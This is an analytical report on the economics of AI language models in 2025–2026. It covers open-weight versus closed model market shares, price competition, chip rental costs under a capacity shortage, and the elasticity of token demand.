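More recent figures group models by country of origin, not by whether their weights are open. Yicai Global reports that six Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens (53%) in the week to November 22. Growth rates in the same report imply a share of about 61% a week earlier. Most popular Chinese models have open weights, so open models probably still had more than half of the traffic, but their lead may have been shrinking.

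Closed models lost market share even though their use grew. Between January and July 2026, weekly use of closed models from the four big American developers grew nearly threefold, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Use of all other models grew more than 15-fold, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Some customers must have switched, but these totals suggest that open-weight models grew mainly by attracting new work.

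A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. In Nagle and Yue's data, open-weight models had 21% of the tokens but only 4% of the revenue. In one week of September 2025, closed models from the leading developers brought in $4.2 million on OpenRouter and open ones $142,000. If closed models still cost six times as much in mid-2026, a 69% share of tokens would be about 27% of spending:

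(0.69 ÷ 6) ÷ (0.69 ÷ 6 + 0.31) = 0.27

Large companies probably use open-weight models less than OpenRouter's customers do. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But developers were 12 percentage points less likely to put an open model into production, meaning a live product or business process, than a closed one. Bigger companies put closed models into production more often than smaller companies did, but this was not true of open models.

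In Mozilla's survey, 17% of respondents named poor performance as a challenge with open models, while 27% named infrastructure costs and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate these problems. There is no comparable measure of actual spending by large companies.

### The open-closed lag

Mozilla reports an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Its own estimate is 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR expresses this as the time the task would take a person, at the length where the model succeeds half the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months:

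log2(1.74) × 5.5 months = 4.4 months

The lag used to be longer. On GPQA, Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. In Mozilla's data, open models also progress faster than closed ones, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. If open and closed models continued at their current rates, open models would catch up in less than a year. These rates are a weak basis for a forecast because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction and a single closed release can widen the gap again. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook it within days.

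The lag also varies widely around its average, depending on the kind of work. Mozilla collected test results for mid-2026, most of them reported by the models' developers. Kimi K3 led at building websites and scored 88.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8 on a test of work in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap was widest in finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

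A closed developer's quality premium could therefore last less than four months for web development and much longer for work with very long documents.

### Which models are the best value

In September 2026, Mozilla concluded that open models had "caught up on capability and price." The best open model in its comparison scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much. A few weeks later, the data company Village reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026). It found that an open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of price points at the end of June but only 3% on October 31.

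To get these figures, Village estimated each model's capability from public benchmarks and its cost per task from the bills of the organizations that ran them. It set 201 budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 300% of what a task cost on GPT-5 at high effort. For each budget, it identified the most capable model a buyer could afford. The table shows the share of budgets for which that model had open weights at the end of each quarter.

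| | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6% | 42% | 19% | 32% |
| 2025 | 7% | 7% | 52% | 30% |
| 2026 | 26% | 41% | 20% | 3% (October 31) |

The share fluctuates sharply because it counts only the best model at each budget. If a closed model becomes slightly better than an open one at the same cost, the open share can fall from 100% to zero across a wide range of budgets, although a buyer would hardly notice the difference. In June, DeepSeek V4 Flash alone was the best model at nearly a third of the budgets. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 have since replaced it at most of those budgets.

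The result also depends on the range of budgets. When Village widened the range to 0.3%–1,000% of GPT-5's cost, the open share in October rose from 3% to 16%. This implies that open models won almost every budget between 0.3% and 1%, unless they also won some at the very top of the range. The models at these low budgets are tiny and can run on cheap hardware, but they still matter to anyone with a large volume of simple work.

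List prices support the direction of Village's finding. GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 cost less than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for new input and for output. Among more capable models, GPT-6 Sol costs the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models are no longer automatically cheaper in either group. But DeepSeek charges very little for cached input, so V4.1 Flash could still be cheaper for coding agents.

Buyers have not behaved as if closed models were the better choice at 97% of budgets. According to Yicai Global, DeepSeek models held the top two places on OpenRouter for five consecutive weeks up to November 22, and V4.1 Flash was still first in early December. Some of those buyers may not have switched to closed models yet. Others may get better value from DeepSeek on their own tasks than Village's averages suggest. Village's evidence is enough to show that closed developers have become competitive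 at low prices, but the exact figure of 3% deserves little weight.

### How closed developers respond

Du writes that every major open-source release leads to measurable price cuts by closed competitors. This would be strong evidence for a price cap, but the claim appears only in the paper's policy discussion, and Du never tests it release by release. The closest result is a statistical test that dates a change in the price trend to May 2024. DeepSeek-V2 came out around then at $0.14 per million input tokens, but so did OpenAI's GPT-4o, at a much lower price than GPT-4, and the test can't separate their effects. Du also searched for the date with the strongest result, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence.

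A closed model's price usually stays the same after launch. Demirer and colleagues found that a new version often costs the same as the one it replaces. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet had nearly identical prices. Any response to open-weight competition would therefore appear mainly in new models, as either better quality at the old price or a cheaper version.

OpenAI launched cheaper models after two DeepSeek releases. In July 2024, about two months after DeepSeek-V2, it launched GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million input tokens, almost the same as DeepSeek's price. In January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek R1, it launched o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. OpenAI can't have developed o3-mini in 11 days, so R1 could have influenced its price or launch date but not the decision to build it. Cheap open models also did not stop OpenAI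 from charging more for its top model. Four weeks after o3-mini, it released GPT-4.5, its most expensive general model at the time, at $75 for input and $150 for output.

Village's quarterly figures show the same pattern over a longer period. The open share of best buys peaked four times between 2024 and mid-2026, and it fell by 40% or more in the quarter after each peak as closed developers released cheaper models. This suggests that closed developers may have been responding to open competition, but any series falls after a peak by definition, and they might have released the same models on the same schedule anyway.

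OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 are a better test because they applied to models already on sale.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 |
| Late July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | $1 / $6 to $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% | $2.50 / $15 to $2 / $12 |
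| By September | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 to $4 / $20 |
| September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |

OpenAI credited its July price cuts to efficiency gains, but those gains were too small to account for the whole cut to Luna's price. They also don't explain why OpenAI passed the savings on to customers, since a company without competitors would normally keep part of them as profit. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* noted that cheap Chinese models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

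OpenAI's July price cuts don't look like a direct response to Kimi K3, which competed most closely with Sol, the one model whose price OpenAI left alone. OpenAI made the deepest cut to Luna, its smallest model, in the part of the market where DeepSeek V4 Flash had been the best buy a month earlier. This is consistent with a response to cheap open-weight models in general, but also with a response to closed models, since Google had just released the fast and efficient Gemini 3.6 Flash.

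Sol's later discount is just as hard to interpret. It brought Sol's price closer to Kimi K3's, but also to just below that of Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than Kimi.

DeepSeek, meanwhile, raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on August 16, which Mozilla identifies as the first increase in the list price of an open model. OpenAI still halved the price of its smallest model again in September, when it replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna. If OpenAI had only wanted to match DeepSeek, it would have had less reason to cut its price after DeepSeek's increase. Competition from Anthropic and Meta, which both now sell small models at the same price as Luna, is at least as plausible an explanation.

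Overall, the evidence suggests that closed developers respond to open-weight competition by offering cheap versions of their models. They have repeatedly cut prices where open-weight models were strongest, while charging as much as before, or more, for their best models. But no study has separated the effect of open-weight competition from the effects of falling costs and competition among the closed developers themselves.

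### Substitution within and between the two groups

If open-weight models strongly limited closed prices, buyers would switch between the two groups when prices changed. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a study from NYU's Stern School of Business, estimates how much buyers switch, using weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly ever changed, so there were almost no responses to measure. Lisk therefore combined 53 models into 20 products, such as all of one developer's flagship models. A product's average price can still change when its developer adds a model or customers move among its models.

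The study uses a nested logit model, a standard method for estimating demand when some products are closer substitutes than others:

ln(product's share) − ln(outside share) = α × ln(price) + σ × ln(product's share of its group) + other factors

The groups are open and closed models, and the outside share is demand that none of the 20 products serves. Lisk estimates σ at 0.78, where 0 would mean that the division between open and closed makes no difference and 1 would mean that buyers never switch between the two.

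When one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. Substitution within the groups is therefore about 15 times as strong as substitution between them, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 49.

Lisk had to assume the size of the outside market. The ratio barely changes if total demand is 1.5 times OpenRouter's traffic instead of 2 times, but it becomes unstable at 2.5 times, and at 3 times the model gives impossible results. A bigger problem is that Lisk divided the market only into open and closed models. Most popular open models are Chinese and cheap, while most popular closed ones are American and expensive. If buyers really care about a model's origin or quality, Lisk's results would still show the division as an effect of open weights.

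The estimates also cover only reactions within weeks, not what a company does when it next rebuilds its product. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that open models' share does change with relative prices and capabilities. That evidence is compatible with the estimates if most of the change comes from new releases and new customers. The same is true of the growth in 2026, when traffic to open models rose enormously and traffic to the big closed developers also rose.

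Lisk's result suggests that a closed developer thinking about raising its prices should worry mainly about other closed developers, at least in the short run. Open-weight models would limit its prices more slowly, by winning customers who are choosing a model for the first time.

### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors also seem to have changed their minds about which companies open-weight models threaten. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 came out. The American market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell the most.

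| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |

According to Taboga, R1 seemed to show that developers could build and run a leading model with far fewer chips, which was bad news for Nvidia. Kimi K3 did not suggest this because it was expensive by the standards of open models. It competed with products that other companies already sold, and the companies most like Moonshot lost the most. Before Kimi K3, Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had made the highest-scoring open-weight model.

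These are raw price changes, and Taboga doesn't treat them as effects of the releases. Both periods fell in earnings season. In July 2026, chip stocks were also falling in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures that trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades can move the price.

Even so, the losses after Kimi K3 match Lisk's finding that open-weight models compete mainly with one another. Anthropic's futures fell by less than the Nasdaq 100 and OpenAI's by only somewhat more, while Zhipu lost over a third of its value. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open-weight models, barely fell. Taboga argues that companies like these can earn money from cloud services and existing customers even when the model becomes cheap, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax have much less other business to rely on.

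## How demand and scarce computing capacity set today's prices

Competition pushes prices down to serving cost only if some seller has room for more customers. A host whose chips are fully used gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, because it couldn't serve the customers it won. Chips were scarce for most of 2026, so prices also depended on how much capacity existed and how much buyers would pay for it.

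### Prices when capacity runs out

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, illustrates this with three suppliers of an identical product. Each can make ten units, at a cost per unit of $10 for supplier A, $15 for B and $20 for C. Buyers want 25 units at a price of $20. A and B together can make only 20, so buyers need C, which won't sell for less than $20. All three therefore charge about $20.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Profit per unit | Total profit |
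|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

A and B sell everything they make because they can charge slightly less than C. C recovers the cost of its five units but earns nothing towards its fixed costs, such as interest on its equipment loans. If C goes bankrupt, only 20 units are left, and the price rises above $20 until some buyers give up or a new supplier enters.

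New capacity lowers the price. Suppose A doubles its output to 20 units, and buyers want 28 units at $15. A and B can now meet all the demand, so the price falls to $15 and C stops selling. B only breaks even. A earns $5 on each of its 20 units, the same $100 as before, so buyers get the whole benefit of its expansion.

Thompson's supplier C has five units to spare, but in a full shortage no supplier has any. If buyers want 40 units at $20 and the suppliers can make only 30, the price rises until buyers want just 30. If that price is $35, A earns $25 per unit above cost, B earns $20 and C earns $15. The $15 that even C earns is scarcity rent, income above cost that exists because capacity is short. A and B earn more only because their costs are lower.

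Thompson thought that in July 2026 demand for leading models exceeded what the available chips could serve. How high the price goes in a shortage depends on the buyers. Evans writes in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the price settles somewhere between the sellers' marginal cost and the return buyers get from the work, and that nobody yet knows either figure well.

A chip shortage also raises the most a closed developer can charge, because the companies hosting competing open-weight models need chips too. In the earlier example, an open model cost $0.40 per task, and a closed developer could charge up to $1.80 if a failure cost the buyer $20. If chip rents double and hosts pass on the whole increase, the open model costs $0.80 and the closed developer's maximum price rises to $2.20. A closed developer with chips on an old contract would still pay $0.30 to serve the task, so its maximum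 profit would rise from $1.50 to $1.90. If it had to pay the new rents, its maximum profit would rise only to $1.60.

### Does the shortage shelter closed developers?

Thompson argues that the shortage has created a "price umbrella", meaning that the leading sellers charge so much that weaker ones look cheap. He doubts that Chinese models cost less to serve than American ones. He thinks they seem cheaper only because Anthropic and OpenAI have too few chips to meet demand and so charge far more than they otherwise would.

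The high prices depend on the quality premium as well as the chip shortage. If every seller were equally short of chips, the hosts of open-weight models would also be turning customers away and raising their prices. Thompson himself points out that buyers want Anthropic's and OpenAI's models specifically, and that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI have sold capacity to Anthropic because their own models attract less demand. New chips would remove the scarcity rent, but buyers would still pay extra for a better model.

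OpenAI's price cuts in July can make sense even though the company is short of chips, because a small model uses much less chip time per token. Suppose a chip can produce 0.3 million output tokens an hour with a large model priced at $40 per million, or 24 million with a small one priced at $0.50 per million. Either way, revenue is $12 per chip-hour. A developer short of chips can therefore sell a very cheap model beside one that costs 80 times as much, and should compare them by revenue per chip-hour.

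Price cuts on the largest models are harder to reconcile with a severe shortage. When Anthropic cut the price of its top model by 20% in November, it was serving the model more cheaply, losing customers to rivals, or less short of chips than before. The shortage was probably keeping prices up in the summer, but the evidence for this had weakened by the end of the year.

### Chip rents in 2026

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected rents for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to drop as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. Financial analysts criticized cloud companies for spreading the cost of a chip over six years. But rents recovered, and according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026.

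The sharpest increase came between early March and late April, when the hourly rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, more than doubled on an index from the data company Ornn. Tunguz noticed that the jumps coincided with major model releases, and that the B200's premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour. The premium grew partly because GPT-5.5 could handle longer prompts, which required more memory than the older chips had.

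| B200 measure | Period in 2026 | Rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, spot | Early March to late April | $2.31 to $4.95 | +114% |
| Ornn, spot | Early September to early December | $6.38 to $8.92 | +40% |
| SemiAnalysis | Early September to early December | $5.52 to $6.62 | +20% |
| Silicon Data, spot | May to November | n/a | +28% |
| Silicon Data, 12-month contracts | May to November | n/a | +22% |
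| Silicon Data, 24-month contracts | May to November | n/a | +14% |

The autumn figures from Ornn and SemiAnalysis come from TechCrunch (2026), and the Silicon Data figures come from 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. All the indexes rose, but by different amounts, and in December Ornn's rental price was 35% higher than SemiAnalysis's for the same chip. Some of these differences may come from whether an index uses asking prices or transaction prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the two for the H100 in mid-October and found a median advertised rate of $3.53, 29% above the rate in an index of transactions.

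Long contracts give some idea of how long buyers expect the shortage to last. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure future chips, which makes sense only if they expected rents to stay high or feared getting no chips at all. From May to November, spot rents rose twice as much as rents on 24-month contracts, which would be consistent with buyers starting to expect some relief within two years.

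By late November there were signs that the shortage had already begun to ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that Anthropic was handing chips back and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11.

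The index companies told TechCrunch a few days later that they saw no fall in demand. Ornn recorded one small drop in on-demand rents, when new American rules stopped data centers from renting advanced chips to Chinese users. The head of one small cloud company estimated the rules might return a gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a serious glut.

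These accounts may not conflict, because rents can be 40% higher than three months ago and still have fallen in the past two weeks. SpaceX's new rate, if it is an hourly price per chip, is still above Ornn's spot rate. The brokers' stories are an early warning, but the indexes are better evidence of what most buyers were paying in early December, when chips were still expensive.

### How fast capacity is growing

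Sellers' statements suggest a long shortage. On summer earnings calls that Tunguz collected, Alphabet's chief executive said the company was still short of supply, and Amazon's Andy Jassy expected too little capacity to meet demand in both 2026 and 2027, even though Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026. These companies have a reason to emphasize demand because they want investors to approve of that spending, but they are also investing their own money based on that forecast. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta told investors to expect about $730 billion of combined capital spending in 2026, 78% more than the year before.

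Spending takes time to become working capacity because a chip needs memory, a data center and power. Tunguz reports that contract prices for one generation of the memory used in AI chips had risen 20% by June, and that forecasters expected the price of the next generation to double in 2027. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) warns that data centers could also become a bottleneck if Nvidia and other suppliers make more chips than they can install. It adds that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, so some of the demand for chips depends on Nvidia's own finances.

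Demand could change just as quickly. Evans attributes the crunch in the first half of 2026 almost entirely to software development, a fairly small field. He argues that if AI became as useful to hundreds of millions of consumers as it is to software developers, today's infrastructure couldn't serve them at any price. A much smaller increase in demand would use up the new capacity.

### Who keeps the scarcity rent

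The extra money that buyers pay in a shortage passes through several companies. Thompson describes Nvidia selling chips at a very large margin to SpaceXAI, which rents them to Anthropic at another high margin. In this account, Anthropic can afford the rent because it marks up its tokens even more. Invented figures for one chip-hour show how these margins add up.

| | Receives | Pays others | Keeps |
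|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $2.00 | $0.50 (manufacturing) | $1.50 |
| Cloud company | $6.00 | $2.50 (chip $2.00, power $0.50) | $3.50 |
| Developer | $12.00 | $6.00 (chip rent) | $6.00 |

The developer's gross margin is 50%. But manufacturing and power cost only $1 of the $12 an hour that the customer pays, so the margin for the whole chain is 92%. If new capacity cuts the chip rent to $3, the cloud company keeps $0.50. The customer benefits only if competition makes the developer pass on the saving. Otherwise the developer's profit rises to $9 an hour.

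Cloud companies' actual margins seem to be large at current spot rents. According to 中财网, a cloud company can recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. If a chip earned that rent for five years, it would bring in about 6.7 times its purchase price, before interest, power and staff costs. Most owners probably earn less, since many rented out their chips on long contracts before rents rose. Nobody knows what a chip will earn in its fourth or fifth year.

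Evans cites widespread reports that developers earned gross margins of 40% to 50% on inference in mid-2026, equivalent to a markup of 67% to 100%. The costs used to calculate these margins include server rent or depreciation but exclude training. Depreciation spreads a server's purchase price over its useful life, so the margin depends on how long the developer assumes its servers will last. Suppose a developer assumes five years and has $40 of depreciation and $15 of other costs for every $100 of revenue. Its margin is 45%. If it assumed seven years for the same servers, depreciation would fall to about $29 and the margin would rise to 56%.

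Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence, though it covers one company and doesn't separate serving from training. The share of Anthropic's revenue left after all compute costs fell from 52% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 42% in the third. For Anthropic, at least, these figures are hard to reconcile with Evans's statement that training costs far more than revenue. The fall also suggests that a larger share of customers' money was going to chips by the autumn, but Anthropic may simply have trained more.

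Scarcity explains only part of each of these margins. Without a shortage, Nvidia would still earn a large profit because its chips are hard to replace, and a closed developer would still earn a premium for quality.

### Falling token prices and rising chip rents

In 2026, token prices fell while chip rents rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He concludes that providing AI costs more than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing.

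The two trends don't prove this, because they measure different things. Chips are rented by the hour, and the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour keeps growing. If rents rise 28% while each chip produces twice as many tokens, the cost per token falls 36%. Anthropic also reported a small operating profit in the second quarter, which would be impossible if everyone were selling below cost. But hosts that rent chips at spot rates and can't improve their software that quickly are in trouble, because they have to sell more tokens every hour to break even.

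How rents change when chips become more productive depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought for a one percent change in price. If buyers respond strongly to cheaper tokens, they spend more in total, and the chips become more valuable.

The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in the 19th century. More efficient engines made coal power cheaper, and Britain burned more coal. In the Jevons paradox, total use of a resource rises even though each unit of output needs less of it. Popular accounts of AI often use the term more loosely, for any increase in use after a price cut, which happens with nearly every product.

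Demirer and colleagues state the condition for a competitive market in which the price p equals a constant marginal cost. Total spending is p × D(p), where D(p) is the quantity buyers want at that price. A fall in cost raises total spending only if the elasticity is greater than one. If the price of a chip-hour stays the same, spending is proportional to the chip-hours used, so the same condition determines whether total computing rises. When the price of a token halves, the results are:

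| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | Falls 29% |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times as many | Falls 13% |
| 1.0 | Twice as many | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | Rises 41% |

In a shortage, the number of chips is fixed for a while, so prices adjust instead. Suppose every chip starts producing twice as many tokens. Sellers have to lower the price per token until buyers take all the tokens. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, the price falls 37% and revenue per chip rises 26%, so the chip's owner can charge a higher rent. If the elasticity is 0.8, the price falls 58% and revenue per chip falls 16%.

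Falling token prices and rising chip rents are what we would expect if demand were elastic. We would also expect them if elasticity were low but demand were growing for other reasons, such as better coding agents. To tell these explanations apart, we need evidence on how buyers respond to price alone.

### Estimates from ordinary price changes

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand from about 32,500 daily observations of hosts selling open-weight models on OpenRouter. A simple comparison across models gave 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to both cost more and sell more. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11.

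That estimate is barely high enough for a Jevons effect, and its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. More importantly, it measures demand for one model at one host. Suppose five hosts each sell 100 tokens, and one cuts its price by 10%. It sells 11 more tokens, nine taken from the other hosts and two from new use, so its elasticity is 1.1. If all five cut their prices by 10%, they can't take customers from each other. Each sells only about two more tokens, so the elasticity for the whole market is 0.2. The split between nine and two is invented, but the market elasticity must be lower whenever some of the extra sales come from rivals. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect.

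For the broader product groups that Lisk studied, the average elasticity was 0.78. This is lower than the figure for a single host, as expected, though it rises to 1.10 if OpenRouter's share of the total market is larger than Lisk assumed. This elasticity still includes switching between developers. Under Lisk's equation, if all 20 products became 1% cheaper together, use would rise by about 0.1% (the price coefficient of 0.211 multiplied by 0.5, the share of the market that Lisk assumes is outside the 20 products).

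An elasticity of 0.1 is implausibly low for AI demand over several years. Lisk assumes the market grows in step with OpenRouter's traffic, so if cheaper tokens lead companies everywhere to build more AI products, the method counts the added demand as background growth rather than a response to price.

### The discounts of July and August 2026

Prices on OpenRouter changed much more in the summer. From July 27 to August 14, it sold GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna at a 50% discount. OpenAI cut its own prices for both models on July 30, and OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* confirms that the two cuts applied together. In total, Terra's input price fell 60%, from $2.50 to $1.00 per million tokens, and Luna's fell 90%, from $1.00 to $0.10. The price list of LLM Gateway, another router, shows that OpenAI cut prices for cached and output tokens by the same percentages as for new input,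 so the discount didn't depend on the mix of tokens a customer bought.

For changes this large, the elasticity is the logarithm of the change in quantity divided by the logarithm of the change in price. For Terra, that is ln(5.6) ÷ ln(2.5), or 1.9. GPT-5.6 Sol had no discount until August 17, so it serves as a comparison.

| | Terra | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price from July 30, compared with launch | 40% | 10% | 100% |
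| Daily tokens, compared with July 8–26 | 5.6 times | 13.8 times | 1.11 times |
| Implied spending by buyers | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 | n/a |

Adjusting for Sol's growth and for the smaller discount in the first three days gives 1.8 to 2.0 for Terra and 1.1 to 1.3 for Luna, so buyers spent more on both models at the lower prices. One weakness is that all three models launched on July 9, so the comparison period covers their first weeks, when many customers hadn't tried them yet. Sol was just as new, but as a flagship model it may have attracted customers faster.

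As with the estimates for single hosts, the market's response depends on where the extra tokens came from. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that about three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. But because market shares always add up to 100%, this calculation would give the same result even if every extra token were new use and nobody had switched.

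Although competitors' share of use fell during the discounts, their volume rose slightly. If their volume had stayed flat, the change in shares would mean that OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about 6%, and that about four-fifths of the increase in Terra and Luna use was new to the marketplace. That estimate of new use is probably too high, because OpenRouter's traffic had been growing by 7% or 8% a week since January, and competitors would normally have gained about 20% between the two periods. Their slight rise suggests that they lost a good deal of business they would otherwise have won. OpenRouter reports that Anthropic's volume didn't grow at all.

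Tokens that were new to OpenRouter may not have been new use of AI either. The 50% discount applied only there, so a company that normally bought Terra from OpenAI could halve its bill by sending its requests through OpenRouter. For these reasons, the elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1 are upper limits on how strongly usage would respond within a few weeks if every seller made a similar price cut.

### Responses that take longer

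When the discounts ended on August 14, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled. Over the next six days their average use was 38% higher than during the discounts. OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the discounts still used them, and 18% used them at least as much as before.

Demand probably rose despite the higher prices because some large customers had tested the models while they were cheap and moved a product to them a few weeks later. Luna's list price was still 80% lower than at launch, so these customers would still have had enough reason to finish the move. Six days is too short to be sure, and a single customer could have changed the result. But the episode illustrates how long customers can take to respond to a price, even when they only have to change models.

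Building a new application takes longer still. Demirer and colleagues note, in discussing their own estimates, that companies need time to decide whether and how to use language models, so a price change may have little effect within weeks while years of falling prices increase use enormously. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew 29-fold in the year to November 2026. If the price of a fixed capability fell 5- to 10-fold over the same year, and nothing else changed, the elasticity would be between 1.5 and 2.1. But coding agents also improved, more companies learned about AI, and OpenRouter may have gained business from other sellers. The long-run elasticity could be above one, but this growth isn't enough to establish that.

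Company spending is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* cites data from Ramp, which tracks business payments, showing that monthly AI spending per employee rose nearly 50% in July 2026 among the 1% of firms that spent the most. OpenAI's price cuts came at the end of that month, so they can't have caused much of the increase. By late November, use was still surging but spending had slowed sharply, and Ramp's lead economist told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing fastest.

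Growth slowed but didn't turn negative, so this doesn't show that elasticity is below one. But it does suggest that experience has two opposing effects. Buyers find more uses for AI, and they also learn which jobs a cheap model can do. In June, before the largest price cuts, Citadel Securities had already seen high inference costs pushing companies towards cheaper models and more efficient ways of working.

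## Who pays for open-weight models, and whether releases will continue

Competition among hosts leaves no money for training open-weight models. Developers have kept publishing weights anyway, so someone must expect to gain enough to justify the expense.

The table shows three ways to earn back the $200 million cost of training a hypothetical model. The 30% royalty is the most that Moonshot AI has reportedly asked for, and the other assumptions come from earlier invented examples.

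| Source of income | Assumption | Needed to recover $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Selling output at the hosts' price | $0.10 per million tokens above serving cost | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Charging hosts a royalty | 30% of their revenue from the model | $667 million of host revenue |
| Selling more chips | $1.50 kept from every $2 of sales | $267 million of extra chip sales |

The first method would rarely work. The developer would have to sell two thousand trillion tokens, which is more than OpenRouter would process in nine weeks at its late November 2026 rate, and a better model may come out before then.

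### Companies that sell something else

Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Cheap models increase demand for chips and cloud services, so companies that sell these can profit from giving a model away. Stratechery calls this strategy "commoditize your complements". It fits Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, and Amazon, which published Ergo. A phone maker would gain in the same way from a model small enough to run on its phones.

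Lobbying also suggests who benefits. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper 科技日报, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta wrote to oppose early regulation of open models in August, when American officials were considering restrictions. Nearly 200 smaller Silicon Valley companies had already asked the White House not to restrict Chinese open models.

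Alibaba, which runs China's leading cloud service, gives away a more limited version of its flagship Qwen3.8 model than the one it sells. According to 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, the free version accepts only text, in prompts of up to about 262,000 tokens. The version on Alibaba's cloud also accepts images, takes prompts of up to a million tokens and includes built-in tools.

### Developers that charge for service or licenses

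A developer without a large cloud business has to earn money from the model itself. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) reports that Zhipu, for example, earned 724 million yuan in 2025, about three-quarters of it from installing models on customers' own systems. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026, and use still grew by 400%.

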